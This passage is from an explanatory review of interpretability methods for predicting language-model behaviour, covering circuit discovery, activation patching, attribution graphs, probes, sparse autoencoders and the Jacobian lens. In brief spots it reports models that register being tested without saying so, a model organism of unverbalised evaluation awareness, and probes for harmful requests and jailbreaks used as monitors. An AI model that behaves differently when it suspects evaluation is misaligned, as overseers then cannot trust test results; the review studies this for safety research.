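The new method also depends on the fitted model of activations, and some activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on models with up to four layers, random sequences of unrelated tokens and a single output token. A harmful reply from a deployed model is usually many tokens long and follows a meaningful prompt. They cite a 2026 study that comes closer to this case, in which Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. They steer the model's activations towards harm, sample replies, and correct for the steering.

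## How much of a network's behaviour do circuits explain?

The Alignment Research Center's estimates could rest on explanations that no person understands. Circuit analysis tries to identify the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and explain what each part does in terms people can follow. A correct explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the input or removes a part.

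### How researchers find a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and a metric that turns the network's output into one number.
2. Run the network on a prompt, but replace one component's activation with its value from a run on a different prompt. If this activation patching changes the metric a lot, the component carries information that the task needs.
3. Keep the components that matter, then patch again to find the earlier components that feed into them.
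4. Ablate everything else and measure the metric again. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full network's score that it recovers.

Since finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in general, researchers test components one at a time or in small groups and may miss some.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the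 repeated one.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, units that each move information from some positions in the text to others. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They found that some heads respond to the second "John" because the name has appeared before. The output of these heads reaches the S-inhibition heads, which steer the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they copy "Mary". Including several supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads.

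The circuit was tested by replacing every other head's activation with its average over sentences from the same template with random names. This reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness was 3.10/3.56, or 87%. Setting the activations to zero instead gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on their usual values.

### What the 87% leaves out

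This figure is a share of one score on one kind of sentence, so it doesn't measure how much of GPT-2's behaviour the circuit explains. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) intact. MLPs are small networks that process each position separately, and the model can't do the task without them.

The metric also ignores every token except the two names. GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at about 80%. The gap probably comes from sentences where a third token scores highest.

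A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little began to copy the name. A simpler circuit that left out both these backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit that included them.

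A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the two. Random removals gave similar results in both. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original score of 3.56. The circuit therefore does not reliably predict how the model would behave with heads removed.

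The circuit helped predict a failure. Since it works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of cases in which "John" wrongly scored higher than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. The circuit gave a reason to expect more errors but not an estimate of how many, and Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found these sentences without it.

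### Modular addition

The best evidence that a network can be fully understood comes from small networks that do arithmetic. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, in this case 113. Hours on a 12-hour clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so 9 + 5 = 2.

The network treats numbers as angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a sum of terms of the form

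cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

for a few whole numbers k. Every term equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1 alone, the right answer to 9 + 5 scores 1 and the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding a term with k = 5 gives the right answer 1 + 1 = 2 and the wrong one 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. The network can compute these terms from sines and cosines of a and b separately, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

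Someone who knows this formula can work out the network's scores for any pair of numbers and identify which parts of the calculation the network needs. Few other networks can be described this completely.

### A rival explanation for the same network

Researchers have disagreed about how even networks this small work, which is a reason for caution. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five or six items. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had already examined the same setup and concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues found almost no sign of matrix multiplication and argued that the neurons instead sort permutations into classes.

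The simplest classes are even and odd. A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce. Combining two permutations gives an even one if they are in the same class and an odd one if they are not. One neuron receives +1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. The total is 0 when the result is even and 2 or −2 when it is odd. Other neurons sort permutations in the same way by facts such as which item ends up in third place. Enough of these facts identify the whole permutation.

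On this account, ReLU discards useful information when it turns the −2 into 0, and the network needs extra neurons to make up for it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2, should therefore improve performance, even in a network that never trained with it. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account does not predict.

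Most of the evidence for the matrix account fits both explanations. The two explanations also predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs, because the trained networks almost always give the right answer. Anyone who knows this can predict the outputs without a theory of the mechanism. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone alters the network.

### Many circuits that pass the same tests

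Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, the function used in the first section's four training examples, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

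In one tiny network, researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly by itself. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 different interpretations fitted each circuit's activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations of the network.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. An algorithm passed if changing those neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways in total to match their intermediate values to neurons.

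As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Many of these circuits presumably overlap, and preferring small ones would exclude some, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity still didn't narrow them to one. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Researchers also haven't agreed on which tests an explanation should pass, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving.

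Having several explanations of a network's behaviour is not a problem for predicting its outputs on inputs where the explanations all agree. On new inputs, they may disagree, and the network's components can also change roles.

### When patching misleads

Researchers often patch one direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can lead them to identify a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

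Their example is a network that returns its input x unchanged. Its three hidden units have activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

Now suppose we patch in information from a run on the input 5, along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase equally. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 1 to each. The activations become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Without the patch h₂ never changes, yet the result makes the direction seem to carry the input.

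Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used an optimiser to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to record which name came first, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer. Patching this direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, increased the difference by 8%.

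They then split the direction into a part that later layers can't read and a part that they can. Patching the first part had no effect, and patching the second reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. In the same test, a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept most of its effect. Patching the whole direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and patching only the readable part reduced it by 127.5%.

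According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others replied in 2024 that explanations found this way can still be useful for prediction and control. The direction does predict how the patched model will behave, but that gives no reason to think the unpatched model uses the direction.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding circuits on individual prompts. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features are active on a prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the output.

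The researchers first build a replacement model by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original model's MLP layers using features of which only a few are active at once. The largest version for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. With the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

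To study one prompt, researchers correct the remaining differences between the replacement model and the original. If an MLP layer's true output is 10 and the features supply 8, an error node supplies the other 2. They also fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. The corrected replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. An error node has no inputs in the graph, so researchers cannot trace where its contribution came from.

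With these parts fixed, a feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight, and each feature's input is the sum of these effects. The full graph can have millions of connections. Removing its least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main kinds of path, one that tracks the approximate size of the sum and one that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activations of chosen features. Reversing the features that represent a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

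Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions of how a change would spread through the model were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew quickly over further layers.

Some graphs explain very little. When Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. Holding the attention weights fixed causes a different problem. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model had matched B to 1945, because that step depended on attention. In the companion paper on Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave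 them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Composition, recall and the training data

One of the companion paper's examples is a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer "Austin" from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital. The graph shows both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer, and a more direct path runs from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depends on the intermediate step and not only on the direct link.

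This is useful for predicting a model's answers from its training data. Even if a search of the data for the whole question finds nothing, the model could still answer it by combining two facts from unrelated documents. If a model combines facts this way, a forecaster should search for each fact separately.

The graph can't show which documents the model learned those facts from, whether the full question was among them, or how the answer would differ if the model had been trained without a particular document. The graph depends only on the weights and the prompt, and different datasets could have produced the same weights. Answering questions about the data requires retraining or data attribution.

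### Reading weights without choosing a prompt

A network's weights are the same for every prompt, so reading them directly might allow more general predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried this at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights.

Multiplying together the weights along each path through the model gives the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the others and on the output, about 331 million connections in all. Many of these are unintended results of superposition. The model represents each of its 4,096 tokens with a list of only 256 numbers, so it can't keep them fully separate, and strengthening one useful connection changes others.

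For example, the model correctly predicts the "E" that follows "IN" at the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections outweigh this one, so it does little harm to the model's predictions, but a person who read only the largest weight would have wrongly predicted "utions".

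Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effect on the output probabilities and removed the weakest connections. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way of selecting connections. Their method also still requires some choice of inputs, because they used about 537 million tokens of text to measure the effects.

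In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked the simpler question of when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. In a model trained on Python code, one successful rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

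To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/(L_removed − L₀),

where L₀ is the original loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss with the weight partly restored. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the rule brings it back down to 2.02, the recovery is 80%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75%, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

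They tested two sparse models, whose training forced 98–99% of the weights to zero, and two ordinary dense ones. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rule reliably passed across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
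| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights have no reliable rule. Some may need rules that the method can't express, since its rules mostly check one or two nearby words. For example, one weight in the Python model matters inside an open quotation. No rule that looked only at the current token could describe it, because the same mark opens and closes a quotation, but a rule that could look back eight tokens did.

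A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Knowing that a weight matters after "import" isn't enough to predict which module name the model will write next. Models that are easier to read also may not be easier to explain correctly. Turner and colleagues cite Drori's finding that circuits in sparse models can be small and readable but still unfaithful.

### From one token to a long reply

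Most circuits cover one token on a narrow set of prompts, for practical reasons. A metric is easiest to define when one token is right and another is wrong. Patching works best with pairs of prompts that are identical except for one detail. Averaging activations, as Wang and colleagues did, makes sense only if each position plays the same grammatical role in every sentence.

Newer tools relax some of these limits. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) automates the search for circuits on examples of different lengths, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a public software library for finding circuits made of features, has worked on models with up to 14 billion weights. But a circuit for one task still provides little information about others, and a graph for one prompt may not apply to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found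 no feature that was active on all of them.

Explaining a 500-token reply would take 500 attribution graphs, one for each token. Researchers can draw each graph only after running the model on all the text before that token, so the graphs explain a reply that already exists. Researchers also can't rely on running an imperfect circuit in place of the model, because a single wrong token can change the rest of the reply.

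Circuits for single tokens also leave out behaviour that spans many tokens, such as which method the model uses to solve a problem or whether it goes back to correct a mistake. They may be more useful when an early token largely determines the rest of the reply, such as a first word that begins a refusal. A forecaster would then need to predict only that word, but would still have to know that the circuit works the same way on a new request.

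## What can probes reveal about what a model will do?

A circuit is meant to explain how a network produces a behaviour. A probe has a more modest purpose, which is to detect something in the activations, such as a sign that the coming answer will be wrong. The most common kind is the linear probe,

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. To train a probe, researchers run the network on labelled examples and record h for each. They then adjust w and b, leaving the network unchanged, until p is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for those without it. Finally, they test the probe on examples they held back. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for instance, trained probes to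 recognise correct answer options on 90% of a set of school science questions and tested them on the other 10%.

A quicker method, difference of means, computes w as the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones, the same subtraction used to compute persona vectors.

### Decoding, use and prediction

Decoding a property from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses the property, or that the property will predict the network's output on new inputs. A property can also predict an output without helping to produce it.

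Suppose a model's activation h₁ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever h₁ is 1. Another activation, h₂, is 3 for instructions and 0 for questions, and has no effect on refusals. In the probe's training data, every harmful request happens to be an instruction and every harmless one a question. A difference-of-means probe has weights w = (1, 3), and a bias of b = −5 puts its boundary halfway between the two groups.

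| Request | Activations | w·h + b | Predicted chance of refusal | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction (in training) | (1, 3) | 5 | 99.3% | Refuses |
| Harmless question (in training) | (0, 0) | −5 | 0.7% | Answers |
| Harmful question (new) | (1, 0) | −4 | 1.8% | Refuses |
| Harmless instruction (new) | (0, 3) | 4 | 98.2% | Answers |

The probe classifies all of its training data correctly but assigns high confidence to wrong answers on both new kinds of request. Held-out examples from the same source would not expose the problem, because they would contain the same coincidence. Training on all four kinds in equal numbers would give w = (1, 0), which classifies every request correctly. To find out which activation the model uses, researchers would have to change each one and see whether the model still refuses.

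### Will the answer be right?

Researchers can apply a probe after the model has read a question but before it writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on trivia questions to predict whether six models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, would answer correctly. They compared the probes with two forecasts that don't need the activations, one from a classifier that saw only the question's text and the other from the model's own stated confidence. The table gives AUC-ROC scores for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing scores 0.5.

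| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

For the other five models, the text classifier beat the probe on trivia. But on the three other sets of factual questions, the probe beat the text classifier in 17 of 18 comparisons across the six models. The classifier had probably learned which kinds of trivia are hard, while the probe seems to have picked up something about which questions each model can answer. The probe gave fairly robust results when trained on about 160 labelled questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with the full 48,540.

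Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. The probe gave these questions lower scores than it gave questions the models answered incorrectly, so it can help predict when a model will decline for lack of knowledge. These experiments didn't test whether it can also help predict when a model will decline a harmful request.

Probes can also predict whether a model's code will work. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. The probe's average AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Because longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, the paper first removed the part of each activation that was linearly predictable from prompt length.

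Such forecasts can save money. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to choose which of several models should attempt each maths problem. On one benchmark, their method matched the best single model's accuracy at 70% lower cost.

### How far ahead can a probe see?

When a model samples its tokens at random, a probe applied before the first token can't predict which replies to a prompt will be correct, because every reply starts from the same activations and so gets the same score. At best, the probe can predict what share of the replies will be correct.

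Forecasts also tend to get worse when the model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three settings for reasoning effort, on three sets of maths problems. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of five answers was correct. The last three columns give AUC-ROC scores for predicting whether the model would solve a problem.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe | Words in the question |
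|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One possible reason is that more of the outcome depends on steps the model hasn't yet written. At high effort, a more flexible probe recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still there but harder for a simpler probe to read. The flexible probe lost this advantage in a harder test, which involved ranking competition problems by how often the model would solve them. At high effort, its rank correlation with the true order was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. The problems' difficulty for human students was much easier to decode, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across all the models tested.

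A probe that reads activations partway through an answer can mislead about the model's final choice. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict which multiple-choice option an answer would end with. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17.4% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended with different options, it matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The probe had apparently learned to identify the correct option, so it predicts the model's choice well only when the model gets the question right.

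Probes do better just before the output. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes on the top layers identified, with about 92% accuracy, the number a model was about to write. But running the few remaining layers would give the exact token scores with little extra computation.

### Controls and random networks

A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising its training data. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, trained a probe to predict these labels, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on a real property, such as part of speech. If a probe scored 97% on the real labels and 92% on the arbitrary ones, most of its success could come from memorising words.

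A probe can also predict some later tokens correctly from word frequency alone, since "the" is a reasonable guess for any position in an English text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which trains probes to predict the token k places ahead, therefore compares them with a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs.

Another control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting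 for chance findings.

Its experiments compare a trained network with 100 random versions. In BERT, an early language model, probes at every layer predicted whether a film review was positive more accurately than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. Random layers scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe can still recover much of the information in the words themselves.

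The comparison gives a p-value,

p̂ = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random networks. If 3 of 100 match the trained network, p̂ = 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough for a result below 0.05, provided none of them matches the trained one.

A probe that fails this test can still be useful for prediction. The film-review probe predicts the label better than chance, but a classifier given only the text of the review would probably do as well. Passing the test shows that training added something the probe can detect, but not that the network uses it.

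### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons* proposes treating any explanation of a network, including a probe or a circuit, as an estimate made from limited data. Researchers would first state which questions q the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure the error D of an answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = E[D(network's true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

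where E is the average over the chosen questions. A probe's error rate is one example, with "Is the property present on this input?" as the question. Researchers would report L with a margin of error, compare it with results from random networks, and say whether other explanations fit equally well.

The paper illustrates the last step with a network that copies its input X, either 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does one with only B. Both circuits fit the data so far as well as the full explanation does, so an honest report would list all three. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

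When several explanations are equally good, reporting only one would hide how uncertain its predictions for new inputs are. However, the proposal doesn't specify which questions to ask, and in a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish between the explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to help probes ignore misleading cues. If one feature represented harm and another represented instructions, a probe limited to a few relevant features might work better on unfamiliar inputs.

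Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse-autoencoder features with five standard methods that used the activations directly, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, since choosing by test score would favour whichever side had more methods to try. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for only 14 tasks, and including such probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

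They also did worse than plain logistic regression on most of eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language. In two of the three tasks examined more closely, dropping features that looked irrelevant raised the AUC slightly, by 0.024 and 0.052.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They tested the probes on requests from new sources and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A plain linear probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.999 on this test set. Probes on a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data, and probes on about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the test set. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower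 on the test set than the plain probe, so the reconstruction had lost some useful information. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

However, the features had also helped the plain probe by exposing a flaw in its training data. In an early version of the data, only the harmless requests included questions, the same coincidence as in the example with h₁ and h₂. The team noticed because one of the best features for separating the two groups responded to question marks, and they cleaned the data before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such problems.

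The labels in the DeepMind study marked whether a request had harmful intent, regardless of whether the model refused it. When a jailbreak works, the model complies with a harmful request, so a perfect detector of harmful intent would wrongly predict a refusal.

### The Jacobian lens

To train a probe, researchers have to think of a property and label examples of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no labels. It turns a token's activations into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

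The method measures how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones, t′. Averaging these effects over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts gives one matrix per layer,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual final step, which turns the result into a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ. Suppose the final step scores "tea" by an activation's first number and "coffee" by its second, but the layers in between usually swap the two numbers. For the activation (2, 0), the logit lens gives "tea", while the Jacobian lens converts the activation to (0, 2) and correctly gives "coffee".

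When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". Over many such swaps, the new word reached the model's top five choices 88% of the time, so these directions affect the output. The lens can also show steps that never appear in the text. When the model silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" even though the model had written nothing about being tested.

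The lens has several known weaknesses:

- It can name only concepts that have a single-token name, and it doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts.
- Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. Barez and colleagues give the useful range for Sonnet 4.5 as about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.
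- Some lists make no sense to the people reading them.
- Well-practised computations can bypass the directions that the lens reads, and nobody can yet predict which ones will.

Averaging can also hide an activation's effects. If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the rest, the effects cancel and the lens shows no effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the average to the best linear readout and attributes the differences to nonlinear responses and to activations that don't follow a normal distribution.

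The J-lens may also work poorly on small models. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens outperformed it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Anthropic's researchers had studied much larger models and left open whether smaller ones work the same way.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a revision called the J++ lens. They found that some token positions add very noisy effects to the average. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also calculates the effects differently and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

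Few studies have tested how well the lens predicts behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it just before a reply to predict whether a specially trained model would write a particular marker. Anthropic's scoring method had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely above chance. A score based on a longer word list had a median of 0.717, ranging from 0.821 on ordinary conversations to about chance on one benchmark. Although the lens needs no labels, a forecaster still has to decide which words count as a warning.

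### What can a failed probe show?

A probe may fail because the activations lack the information or because the probe has the wrong form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, one simple type of probe did poorly, but logistic probes recovered the model's next number from the same activations. Similarly, no linear probe can detect whether exactly one of two activations is on, but a probe with two hidden units can.

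A probe can also fail because of its training data. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia were close to guessing on GSM8K, but probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well. The models' activations therefore contain some sign of whether they will solve a maths problem, although what the probes learned from trivia did not transfer to mathematics.

At temperature 0, the activations on a prompt always contain enough information to predict the reply, because the rest of the model computes the reply from them. A negative probing result can therefore show only that a certain kind of probe, with a certain amount of data, fails to extract the information from one layer and position, not that the activations as a whole lack it. This is useful when choosing a monitor, especially if the same probe succeeds on cases where the property is known to be present.

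The same caution applies to the Jacobian lens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the lens to look for words related to falsity while a model wrote text based on a false statement in its prompt, and found no sign that the model treated the statement as false. This is some evidence that the model had accepted the statement, but the model could also have represented the statement as false in a form the lens can't detect.

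## Can internals seen on familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

The previous section described probes that were trained on trivia questions and performed close to chance on school mathematics. Two groups have directly tested whether a model's internals on familiar inputs can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. One group compared hundreds of small models trained on the same task, and the other studied a language model with 8 billion weights.

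### Two rules that fit the same strings

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* uses 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every training string satisfies both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

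The counting and nesting rules give different answers for `())(()`. It has three brackets of each kind, so it is valid under the counting rule. But its first three brackets include two closing ones and only one opening one, so it is invalid under the nesting rule. The table also includes a cruder rule, based only on whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

| String | Type in training data? | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
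|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Yes | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `()((` | Yes | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `())(()` | No | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `)(()` | No | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. All of them correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar types. The models then classified 1,000 strings on which the two main rules disagree. Sixty-six models called every string valid, as the counting rule requires, 28 called at least 90% invalid, as the nesting rule requires, and many others fell in between.

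Eighteen models followed the first-symbol rule on the unfamiliar strings. They can't have relied on it for the familiar ones, where it would be right only 75% of the time, and their answers there showed no sign of it. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Several other one-layer models seemed to follow the rule for part of training and then stop.

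### Reading the rule from attention

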